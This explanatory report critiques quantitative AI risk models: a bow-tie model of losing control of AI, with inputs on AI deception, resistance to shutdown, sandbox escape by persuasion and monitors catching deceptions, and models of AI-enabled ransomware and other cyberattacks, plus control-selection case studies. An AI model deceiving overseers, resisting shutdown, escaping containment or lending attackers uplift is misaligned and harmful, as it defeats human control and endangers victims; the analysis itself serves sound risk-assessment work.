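The modellers derived their inputs from published work on AI risk and, to their credit, printed a note on the source of each one. For 11 of the 17 barrier entries on the left, they acknowledge that they had no direct quotation to support the range and inferred it. For instance, they inferred a failure probability of 0.50 to 0.70 for sandboxing partly from informal games in which one person, playing an AI system, tries to persuade another to let it out.

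Some of the citations that look more direct don't support the numbers either. The modellers cite Carlsmith for the claim that power-seeking AI systems resist shutdown about 65% of the time, and they use this figure for the shutdown threat and its kill switches. But *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives 65% estimates for two other questions, whether such systems become feasible and whether they seek power in hugely damaging ways. The modellers also cite his 40% estimate to support the failure probability of scalable alignment, but that estimate is about how hard safe systems are to build, not how often a particular technique fails.

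The modellers attribute several other values to *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. The plan recommends export controls, safety research and a licensing agency. But the executive summary that the modellers cite contains no failure rates for these measures. It also doesn't contain the range of 10% to 80% for loss of control that the modellers attribute to a Gladstone survey of experts.

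They credit a RAND report on extinction risk with the finding that monitoring detects about half of deceptions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist considers whether AI could kill every human, which is a very different question from how often a monitoring system fails.

One input appears to be inverted. The note on access control cites the Gladstone plan as saying that such controls prevent about 45% of proliferation, but the modellers enter 0.45 as the probability that access control fails. That probability should be 0.55. Correcting it would raise the misuse pathway from 2.5% to 3.0%, making it the largest of the six, ahead of deception. The total would rise only slightly, to 13.0%.

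The modellers are somewhat reassured that their 12.8% is close to other estimates, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI. But some agreement was to be expected, because they used Ord's 10%, and surveys that asked AI researchers about extinction, as evidence for their inputs. Ord and Carlsmith were also estimating the chance of a different event, an existential catastrophe, whereas 12.8% is the chance of losing control, which in this model often has a less severe outcome. The model's probability of human disempowerment or extinction is 0.128 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50, or 2.9%, compared with Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10%.

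### Why the interval is so narrow

An interval of 11.3% to 14.4% is very narrow for an event without precedent. The inputs are far less certain than the output. The total would be 4.3% if every input were at the bottom of its range and 30.1% if every input were at the top. The preprint nevertheless presents the narrow interval as a sign of consistency and robustness.

The interval is narrow because the simulation draws 23 inputs independently, so a high value for one usually meets a low value for another and they partly cancel out. In reality the inputs are probably correlated, as the answers in Bates's survey were. If all the inputs rose and fell together, the 90% interval would run from 6.4% to 23.5%. The truth probably lies between the two cases, but the model can't show where. (This concerns uncertainty about the barriers' average strength. The model also assumes that they never fail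 together because of a shared weakness.)

Carlsmith had noticed the same effect in his own estimate. When he entered low and high values for each of his six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed the range a bit, but he warned that it missed some correlations. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about, and he took this as another reason not to put much weight on the numbers.

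The input ranges are also narrow. In the preprint, no input's highest value is more than three times its lowest, while the survey answers Bates used in *Dissolving AI Risk* differed by several orders of magnitude. Surveying people who disagree will generally produce wider ranges than having one research team estimate the values, even on the same subject.

### The severity score

The right side of the diagram shows six consequences that could follow a loss of control, each with a severity score and two or three barriers. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, which it describes as conditional on the loss of control having happened, and concludes that mitigation is effective in most scenarios. If this were right, losing control of advanced AI would usually be a minor event.

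But the figure is unconditional. According to the preprint's formula, the modellers multiplied the probability of each consequence by the probability of the top event before adding up the scores. The table leaves out that step.

| Consequence | Severity | Probability that all its barriers fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 8 | 0.225 | 1.80 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 0.275 | 1.93 |
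| Resource shortages | 8 | 0.225 | 1.80 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 0.390 | 3.51 |
| Disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 0.228 | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 10 | 0.275 | 2.75 |

The products add up to about 14, which is the expected severity if control has been lost. Multiplying by 0.128 gives 1.8, close to the published 1.85. The score is low mainly because loss of control has a low probability in the model. If the base rates were ten times lower, the score would fall to about 0.18, although the barriers on the right would work no better.

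A severity of 14 is also above the top of the scale, which ends at 10. The modellers add the scores of consequences that can happen together, so the maximum total is 52, and comparing the result with that scale makes it look milder than it is. If the six consequences are independent, a loss of control leads to at least one of them 85% of the time, and the mildest has a severity of 7.

The barriers on the right reduce the expected severity in the model by 73%, from 52 to 14. That reduction follows from the assumption that each barrier works between 30% and 55% of the time. The simulation would have produced an equally large benefit for barriers that nobody knows how to build, such as a global emergency shutdown of AI, if someone had entered a failure probability for them.

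The preprint makes a similar mistake about the left side when it claims that the preventive barriers avoid a loss of control in about 87% of simulations. Each simulation produces a probability of losing control, usually near 13%, rather than an outcome in which control is kept or lost.

### What the model is still good for

A bow-tie analysis is simple and quick, and it draws attention to controls, which many other techniques neglect. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, lists these benefits but warns that the technique is prone to oversimplification and often makes existing knowledge explicit without producing new knowledge. Both warnings apply here, and the 12.8% adds little information to the modellers' beliefs about the inputs.

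Making those beliefs explicit has still been useful. Because the modellers published their formula, ranges and reasons, readers can recalculate the total risk, test the controls the modellers left out, and find the access control figure that seems to be reversed. They could do none of this with the total alone. If the table's entries are right, halving the failure probability of compute controls would lower the total from 12.4% to 9.6%, while doing the same for access control would lower it to 11.2%. Readers can also replace any entry they reject and see whether the order changes.

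The model also shows which measurements are missing. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to start from observation. It scores AI models on several factors using their behaviour in tests, then multiplies the scores together. In a proof-of-concept study, the combined scores had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the AI models failed in long simulated tasks in contained environments. GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro considerably more often, although the two have similar capabilities.

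A correlation of 0.57 means the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failures. The score measures how close a model is to conditions in which people could lose control. It isn't a probability, so an analyst couldn't enter it in the bow-tie as a base rate. But experiments like this could show whether deception and resistance to shutdown tend to appear in the same models, which would test the preprint's decision to treat them as separate threats.

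## Ranking what drives AI-enabled cyberattack risk

Cyberattacks leave more evidence than loss of control does, because criminals attack companies every day and some of the results are on record. Murray and colleagues combined that record with expert estimates to build nine risk models of attacks in which criminals or governments use AI. They found that no single factor drives the increase in risk across all nine. The ranking varies by scenario and depends partly on how the modellers collected their estimates.

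### The nine scenarios

Each model calculates yearly risk by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the probability of success and the damage per success. The modellers grade attackers on a scale of operational capacity that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Attacker | Scenario |
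|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing that redirects a company's invoice payments |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords, followed by extortion |
| OC2 | Phishing for login details to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity utility |
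| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity utility |
| OC5 | Theft of designs from a defence contractor |

The modellers take each attack's steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, called tactics. For example, "initial access" means getting into a network, and "lateral movement" means spreading from one machine to others.

Experts give one probability for each tactic, which covers every time the attackers use it during the attack. The alternative was to map every route through one typical network, but data on specific networks are scarce and no single network could represent all the targets. Using one probability per tactic keeps the model small but makes each probability harder to estimate, since an intruder may have to move between machines several times and gets better at it after the first success.

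### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

The baseline in each model is a world where AI gives attackers no real help. The modellers use two benchmarks to estimate AI's effect relative to this baseline. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. When the modellers ran their final simulations in October 2025, they took the best scores to be 55% on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model.

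The expert estimates assume that AI models solve tasks in order of difficulty, but real ones don't. Codex solved five BountyBench tasks, which the modellers rank 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. To turn this result into one level, they added the ranks, which gives 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of these, along with three much harder ones. The "current" level of AI in the nine risk models is therefore approximate.

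The modellers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI, and nine accepted. These nine worked only on the scenario of ransomware against a smaller company. The scenario has ten components that AI might change. Each expert considered every component at five levels of task difficulty, which made 50 sets of estimates per expert in each of two rounds.

The experts spent much of their online workshop, held between the rounds, discussing factors other than technical skill. Some doubted that AI would bring many new groups into ransomware, because joining an established operation takes money and a reputation. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can obtain.

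The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some also seem to have been overconfident. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's should probably give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. Another expert gave the same estimate for every task linked to one component, which would mean that a more capable AI model helps attackers no more than a weak one.

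### How simulated experts compare with human ones

For the other eight scenarios, the modellers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. They also used these simulated experts for the ransomware scenario, to compare their answers with those of the human experts.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound when the model multiplies its factors together, and the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated experts'.

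The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both groups saw the baseline figures before they answered, and a probability that starts at 0.80 has little room to rise. If the human estimate was higher than 0.80, a simulated expert that repeated the baseline would be at most 20% below it. Quantities have no upper limit, so they better test whether the simulated experts judge the effects of AI as people do, and the simulated experts did worse on them.

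The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told it could solve all the easier ones too. As AI became more capable, the human experts' estimates of total risk spread out towards very high values, but the simulated experts' estimates did not. Murray and colleagues suggest that the five invented personalities may have been too similar.

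Three of the four factors are quantities, so if the simulated experts underestimate quantities, the results give too much weight to the fourth factor, the probability of success. An error that affected all four factors equally would matter little for the ranking.

### Ransomware against a smaller company

Murray and colleagues publish every input only for the ransomware scenario. The target is a company with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million, who use a larger operation's ransomware in exchange for a share of the profits. They break in through a known flaw in the company's internet-facing software, copy its data and then encrypt it. They demand payment to unlock the data and to keep it private.

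Nobody knows how many such groups exist, so the modellers estimated the number. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals use rented ransomware and that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. If 40% of the ten-person groups attack companies of this size, 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and 29% of the groups that do both break in through software flaws, about ten groups are left. The modellers put the plausible range at 1 to 40.

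The modellers made three estimates of how many attacks each group attempts per year: 150 based on the group's working capacity, 350 based on past records of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group motivated. They chose 200, giving most weight to capacity. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, but the figure in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate, the same reasoning would give about 550 and 625 attempts. The modellers' estimates of attempts and success therefore depend on each other, although the simulation treats them as separate inputs.

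The table gives the most likely value of each component. The middle column is the baseline, and the last two come from the simulated experts. "Saturated" means the AI model can reliably solve the hardest tasks the modellers used from both benchmarks.

| Component | Without AI | October 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
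| **Probability of each step** | | | |
| Get in (initial access) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Run malicious code (execution) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Gain administrator rights (privilege escalation) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Spread to other machines (lateral movement) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Encrypt the data (impact) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| **Damage per success** | | | |
| Chance that the victim pays | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
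| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Four more steps are needed: finding the data, collecting it, keeping a connection to the network and copying the data out. Each already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI, so the modellers did not ask anyone to estimate them again. Multiplying all nine steps gives the baseline success rate of 6.4%. An average success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected damage is

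10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million per year.

As a check, the modellers calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransom. If everyone who uses rented ransomware earned a similar amount per person, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year, fairly close to one estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the combination of attempts, success rate and ransom, but not each input by itself, because twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total.

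The logarithmic form of Shapley attribution then divides the increase among the four factors. The shares below are calculated from the most likely values in the table, with the other four steps held at their baseline. (Murray and colleagues use averages from their simulation, which give somewhat different shares.)

| Factor | October 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 57% | 44% |
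| Number of groups | 21% | 34% |
| Damage per success | 13% | 9% |
| Attempts per group | 8% | 13% |

On these figures, AI at the October 2025 level multiplies the risk by about 2.4, and saturated AI multiplies it by about 5.3. In both cases, the probability of success contributes most to the increase. Among the individual steps, running malicious code contributes most at the October 2025 level, with 23% of the increase, but getting in contributes most at saturation. A defender who prepares for attackers using AI at the October 2025 level could therefore strengthen the wrong step against attackers using more capable AI.

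These percentages make the total look far more certain than it is. At the October 2025 level, the simulation's 90% range for yearly damage is about $9 million to $1.7 billion, which is much wider than the change AI makes to the most likely values.

### Rankings across the scenarios

Expected damage is higher with AI at the October 2025 level than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, all except ransomware against large companies and espionage. The largest increase is for phishing by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to research people and write personalised emails. But they did not consistently predict more uplift for less skilled attackers, and the number of ransomware groups targeting smaller companies rose more than the number targeting large ones. These results don't support the idea that AI mainly turns beginners into experts.

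The leading factor also varies by scenario. For instance, when criminals steal data with bought passwords, AI at the October 2025 level increases the number of attacks but not their probability of success. A defender who looked only at whether AI makes each attack more effective would miss this increase.

The number of attempts per actor is not the largest factor in any scenario. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract the police and that groups lack the infrastructure to run them. In the ransomware model, an attempt takes about five person-days on average. If AI halved that, the same group would have time for twice as many attempts, but the simulated experts raised the number of attempts by only 8% at the October 2025 level. The human experts disagreed about this in their workshop. Some thought AI would save the group a great deal of technical work, while others doubted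 that the group would use the saved time for more attacks.

The number of attempts is also a quantity, and the simulated experts' answers fell furthest below people's on quantities. If their estimate of 215 attempts per year were 70% below the true figure, the true figure would be about 717, and attempts would rank first, accounting for 62% of the increase. The finding that attempts never rank first therefore depends heavily on whether the simulated experts are right about how criminals would use their time.

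In their summary, Murray and colleagues say AI helps most with the execution, impact and initial access steps of an attack. In the body of the paper, they add lateral movement and privilege escalation, and note that the pattern is inconsistent. For example, initial access is among the most important steps in many scenarios but has a negative score in others.

The longer list is the better description, but it partly reflects which questions the modellers asked. Its five tactics are the same five that the experts estimated again in the ransomware scenario, and a step left at its baseline can't account for any of the increase. The modellers also sometimes set reconnaissance, the search for suitable targets, at 100%, because without a target there is no attack to count. In those cases, any benefit from AI-improved reconnaissance has to appear as a higher probability at a later step.

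Ranking the steps by cost could give yet another order. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that treats a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for an attack, and estimates how much AI reduces its cost. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they expect them to work for more kinds of risk. But lateral movement, or spreading through a network, takes skilled people a lot of time, while software can encrypt files automatically. If AI saves hours on lateral movement without making it more likely to succeed, the saving belongs under attempts per group and won't appear in a ranking of steps by probability.

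The modellers calculated Borgonovo's delta for each factor and found that all four also contribute similar amounts to the uncertainty in total risk. Learning the true value of any one factor would leave most of that uncertainty, so a single study of, say, AI-written malware would not settle the total. Within an individual scenario, some factors may still be more useful to study first. In the ransomware baseline, the highest plausible number of groups is 40 times the lowest, while for attempts the ratio is less than seven, so counting the groups would probably be more useful.

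### Why AI sometimes seems to reduce risk

In the espionage scenario, all four factors fall when attackers gain access to AI at the October 2025 level. The simulated experts expected some decline because they thought the AI tools of the time could mislead highly skilled hackers or slow them down. But they expected such hackers to notice the problem and limit the damage, so they predicted only a small drop in each factor.

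Murray and colleagues think that much of the fall comes from the width of the estimates. For quantities, they fit a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 0 to 80. The average is (0 + 40 + 80) ÷ 6 = 20. Then suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12, with a range of only 5 to 19. The average becomes (5 + 48 + 19) ÷ 6 = 12. The expert raised the most likely number by 20%, but the average fell by 40% because the expert's range excludes very high numbers.

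The simulated experts often gave narrow, symmetrical ranges of this kind, even though they had seen the wider baseline range. The same effect explains some negative scores in scenarios where total risk still rose. It probably also makes some positive scores too low, because a narrower range can cancel part of a real increase. One remedy would be to ask the experts how much AI multiplies each factor and apply the answer to the whole baseline distribution. If an expert expected no change, the average would then stay the same.

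### Where AI adds risk and where a control would lower it

AI has made attacks worse at the steps with a large share of the increase, but a control at one of those steps may reduce risk less than a control elsewhere. In the ransomware scenario, for example, running malicious code has the largest share at the October 2025 level, 23%. If better security software removed all of AI's help with this step, the step's probability would fall from 0.61 to 0.50 and the total risk would fall by 18%.

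AI's effect on the last step, encrypting the data, accounts for only 4% of the increase. The human experts said that attackers fail at this step mainly because of good backups and strong security software on the company's machines, which most smaller companies lack. If a programme to provide offline backups halved the probability that this step succeeds, from 0.82 to 0.41, the total risk would also halve. The backups would work just as well against attackers who don't use AI.

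An analyst can't use the nine models to tell which control is better value for money, because the models don't estimate how defenders would respond to AI. Murray and colleagues left this out because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. To compare controls, an analyst would have to add each one's effect and cost to the models, since halving the value of any step in a single chain lowers the risk by the same amount.

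The risk models also leave out the safeguards on AI models. They assume that every attacker has unrestricted access, either by getting round the safeguards or by using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Murray and colleagues propose multiplying by the probability that attackers obtain this access. This factor should apply only to the extra risk from AI, since criminals without AI would still attack. In the ransomware example, perfect safeguards on every AI model would lower the total risk by at most 58%, back to the baseline.

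Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They are more confident about comparisons, such as which risks to prioritize. That is reasonable when an error affects both sides of a comparison equally, but the simulated experts gave low estimates of quantities and narrow ranges, which affect some factors more than others. The broad finding that AI increases risk in several ways is more reliable than the ranking of factors within any one scenario.

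### Cyber capability since October 2025

Attackers can now use much better AI models than those behind the published results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since far exceeded even the faster trend, although AISI did not yet know whether they were exceptions.

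The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two studies use different tasks and success rates, so the similar pace is more informative than either figure alone.

Tests are also becoming too easy for some AI models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved near-100% results and had begun to exceed the limits of AISI's evaluations. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks. These results suggest that the "saturated" estimates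 are now a better guide than the October 2025 ones, although they don't come from Cybench or BountyBench. The nine risk models have no setting above "saturated", so once an AI model can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, further improvement doesn't change the estimated risk.

The assumption of unrestricted access is also more reasonable now for AI at the October 2025 level. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Both Claude models came out after the October 2025 simulations, so attackers can probably now use AI as capable as the AI in those simulations without getting past a company's safeguards.

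Better indicators would let the estimates track such changes. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the approach's main limitation, and that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal much about its potential impact. It describes work on adding other evidence, such as tests in simulated networks and analysis of what AI models do during a task. Jackson and colleagues add that someone has to be responsible for keeping risk models up to date, and argue for institutions that can do so over time.

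Records of real attacks could help researchers check the rankings. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) used the same MITRE catalogue to classify attacks that Anthropic had investigated over the previous year. Its results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques used, is a good guide to the risk. This is relevant to the nine models because they sort attackers by operational capacity. Researchers can use such records to check whether criminals use AI at the steps with the highest scores, but they would also need data on failed attempts to estimate how much AI improves criminals' chances of success.

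## Choosing controls from a ranking

A ranking of components shows where the risk lies, but developers and regulators need more than that to choose controls. Some high-scoring components are hard or expensive to improve, and a control that reduces one part of the risk can increase another. Controls also interact, so the two that reduce risk most on their own aren't always the best pair. Spacecraft and nuclear engineers have faced these choices for decades. Some of their rankings changed practice, but managers set others aside.

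### From a component to a control

In the earlier example, criminals could misuse or steal a developer's AI model. The misuse pathway has a probability of 0.020 and the theft pathway 0.008. To value a control, an analyst estimates its effect on every probability in the risk model and recalculates the total.

Hiring more monitoring staff, for instance, halved the chance that monitoring misses the criminals and lowered the total by 0.010. But suppose the new staff need access to the systems that hold the model's weights, and this doubles the probability of theft from 0.01 to 0.02. The theft pathway's contribution then rises by 0.008, so the net reduction is only 0.002. Monitoring's importance score would not reflect this, because theft is on a different pathway.

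A control can also reduce risk on several pathways. Suppose the developer shares information about criminal groups with the police, and this lowers the risk from each pathway by 35%. The total falls by 0.0098, almost as much as if the developer halved the filter's failure probability, which affects only misuse. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about AI capabilities: if one capability opens a set of pathways, mitigation can concentrate on that capability. However, the analyst needs a reason for placing a control on each pathway, because the ranking of barriers against loss of control depended largely on how many pathways each barrier was placed on.

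Some side effects never appear in the risk total. Paté-Cornell describes a defence system in which an AI program and a human expert decide whether to let each visitor go further into a company's computer. The visitor may be an attacker or a customer, and turning away a customer loses a sale. If *p* is the probability that the visitor is an attacker, blocking is worthwhile when

*p* × loss from an attack > (1 − *p*) × value of a sale.

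For example, if an attacker would cost the company $10,000 and a sale is worth $100, the company should block anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being an attacker. If a sale is worth $1,000, the threshold rises to about 9%. The best setting for a control therefore depends on how much it burdens legitimate users as well as on the risk. An AI developer faces the same problem with a filter that sometimes refuses harmless questions.

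### Why the two best controls may not be the best pair

Suppose the developer can afford two of three equally priced improvements: halving the filter's failure probability, halving the chance that monitoring misses the criminals, and cutting the probability of theft by 90%.

| Improvements | Misuse | Theft | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0200 | 0.0080 | 0.0280 | |
| Filter | 0.0100 | 0.0080 | 0.0180 | 0.0100 |
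| Monitoring | 0.0100 | 0.0080 | 0.0180 | 0.0100 |
| Security for the weights | 0.0200 | 0.0008 | 0.0208 | 0.0072 |
| Filter and monitoring | 0.0050 | 0.0080 | 0.0130 | 0.0150 |
| Filter and security | 0.0100 | 0.0008 | 0.0108 | 0.0172 |

On their own, the filter and monitoring tie for first place and security comes last. But the filter and security reduce the risk more than the filter and monitoring do. (Monitoring and security give the same result as the filter and security.)

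The filter and monitoring work on the same pathway, so the second improvement can only reduce the risk that the first one leaves. If two controls cut a pathway's risk by the fractions *a* and *b*, together they cut it by

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*.

Here *a* and *b* are both ½, so the overlap is a quarter of the misuse pathway's 0.020, or 0.005. The pair therefore saves 0.015 instead of 0.020. In this model, controls on separate pathways don't overlap, so their savings can be added together.

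A simple remedy is to recalculate after each choice. Once the developer has improved the filter, better monitoring would reduce risk by only 0.005, while security for the weights would still reduce it by 0.0072. The developer would therefore choose security next, which gives the best pair of controls.

Choosing one control at a time can still go wrong if some controls achieve much more together than separately. In the earlier example, two independent pathways each have a probability of 0.6, for a total of 0.84. Blocking either pathway lowers the total only to 0.60, because the harm can still happen by the other. A third control reduces both pathways to 0.35 and lowers the total to about 0.58, so it looks like the best first choice. Adding a block on one pathway then leaves a total of 0.35, whereas the two blocks together would have eliminated the risk, at least in the model.

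Comparing whole control configurations avoids this mistake. Ten controls that can each be on or off give 1,024 configurations, which a computer can check quickly for a simple model. Twenty controls give more than a million, and adjustable settings add many more. If there are too many to check, the analyst can choose controls one at a time and then try swapping each chosen control for one she left out. In the example above, swapping the third control for the second block gives the better pair.

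### When to stop adding controls

Paté-Cornell considers trade-offs at the margin perhaps the most important use of quantitative risk analysis. An analyst can ask how much another million dollars or another day of work would reduce risk, given what the organisation already does. The addition may reduce risk a lot, or so little that the organisation could safely spend less than it does now.

The four controls whose costs appeared earlier illustrate this. As before, suppose a serious attack would cause $1 billion of damage, so lowering its probability by 0.001 is worth $1 million. At each stage, the developer recalculates the total and considers the control that prevents the most expected damage per dollar.

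| Control | Cost | Damage prevented if chosen alone | Damage prevented when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring staff | $2 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Better filter | $4 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| Identity checks for new accounts | $2 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| Stronger security for the weights | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million |

Three of the controls are worth more than they cost when judged separately. But once the developer has hired the staff and improved the filter, identity checks would cost $2 million and prevent only $1 million of damage, so the developer should buy only the first two controls. A developer that is especially averse to a serious attack might still buy the checks, but they would prevent much less damage than they would on their own.

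### The space shuttle's heat tiles

In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck gave NASA a risk analysis of the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat during re-entry. The shuttle's crewed orbiter had about 25,000 black tiles on its aluminium skin. A weak bond or a hit from debris could loosen a tile, and hot gas could then burn through the skin and destroy equipment underneath.

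The analysts divided the surface into zones. As *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* explains, they estimated four things for each zone:

- the probability that a tile comes loose
- the probability that neighbouring tiles follow
- the probability that the resulting gap leads to a burn-through
- the probability that a burn-through disables a critical system

They found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the tile risk. On average, a tile in this group therefore carried about 32 times as much risk as one outside it. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, so a maintenance team that relied only on temperature charts would have missed them.

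The ranking could improve inspections without making them longer. NASA's procedures required technicians to inspect 10% of the tiles in detail before each flight, according to Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*. A random 10% would carry about 10% of the tile risk. If technicians chose the same number from the critical group, those tiles would carry about 57% of the risk, or more if they started with the worst. (Inspecting a tile doesn't remove all its risk, so these percentages are upper limits on the benefit.)

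This ranking changed inspections at Kennedy Space Center. Technicians used the map of critical tiles to decide where to inspect first, and Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that managers did special testing on zones of tiles. NASA also raised the technicians' pay, which addressed a cause that the map couldn't show. Experienced workers had been leaving for better-paid jobs, and those who remained were under pressure to finish quickly. One had spat into the tile glue to make it cure faster, which could have weakened the bond.

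Other recommendations had less effect. Managers at Johnson Space Center, which set the maintenance procedures, concluded that the study did not justify changing them. NASA did not develop an effective way to test the bonds without damaging them, and astronauts still had no way to repair the heat shield in orbit.

A later reanalysis lowered the estimated tile risk from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 3,000. The contractor had counted tiles lost in flight instead of tiles with weak bonds, and only one tile had been lost in 68 flights. When the shuttle lost two more tiles, the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell considered weak bonds the better warning because technicians could find them before tiles fell off.

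The original study had also recommended reinforcing the insulation on the external fuel tank and the booster rockets, since pieces could break off and hit the tiles. Doing this and inspecting the most critical bonds could have reduced the risk from tile failure by about 70%. NASA didn't attach the tank's insulation more securely. In 2003 a piece came off during Columbia's launch and struck the left wing, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry, killing everyone on board.

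The debris seems to have first hit the reinforced carbon on the wing's edge, which the study had generally not covered. Better-attached insulation would have helped there too, because it prevents debris from hitting anything, while inspecting tiles protects only the tiles. The study's estimate of a 70% reduction included only the benefit to the tiles. A control near the start of a pathway can be worth more than a model shows if it also blocks routes that the model omits.

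### Ranking measures for safer anaesthesia

Another of Paté-Cornell's studies ranked several measures for making anaesthesia safer by how much each would lower the risk of brain damage or death. It found that routine problems, such as distraction and a lack of competence, contributed more to that risk than anaesthetists' abuse of drugs or alcohol, which hospitals had been worried about.

| Measure | Reduction in risk |
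|---|---|
| Recertifying practitioners | 23% to 29% |
| Regular simulator training | 16% |
| Better supervision of residents | 14% |
| Limits on time on duty | 6% |

Ranking controls by how much they reduce risk is more useful to a hospital than ranking what goes wrong first. Problems with ventilation and disconnected breathing tubes made up 72% of the events that could start an accident, but training practitioners to recognise and correct trouble could help with many kinds of event.

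The benefit of adopting every measure isn't the sum of the percentages. That sum is 65%, using the higher figure for recertification, but if each measure removed its percentage of the risk left by the others, the total reduction would be about 52%. The reduction could be even smaller because recertification and simulator training may correct the same gaps in knowledge. A hospital that could afford only two measures would need an estimate for each pair. The published figures are guidance about possible policies, and the simulator estimate assumes that experienced anaesthetists learn what they had forgotten.

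A risk analysis by Paté-Cornell and her students led an airline to adopt a new maintenance procedure. Maintenance errors sometimes caused the movable surfaces on the front of an aircraft's wing to drop on one side during flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical moment. Paté-Cornell and her students calculated the probability that it would happen during takeoff, landing or bad weather.

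### How the Reactor Safety Study changed the order of accidents

Before the Reactor Safety Study, US regulators relied mainly on design-basis accidents, which are events a plant's designers have to plan for. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of a major rupture in the reactor's cooling system. Engineers judged which events were credible without calculating their probabilities, so the list of design-basis accidents didn't show which ones contributed most to risk.

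The study examined two broad ways a reactor's core could melt. The first is a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break lets the cooling water escape. The second is a transient, which is any condition that requires the reactor to shut down. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after shutdown, so the plant must still remove that heat to keep the core from melting.

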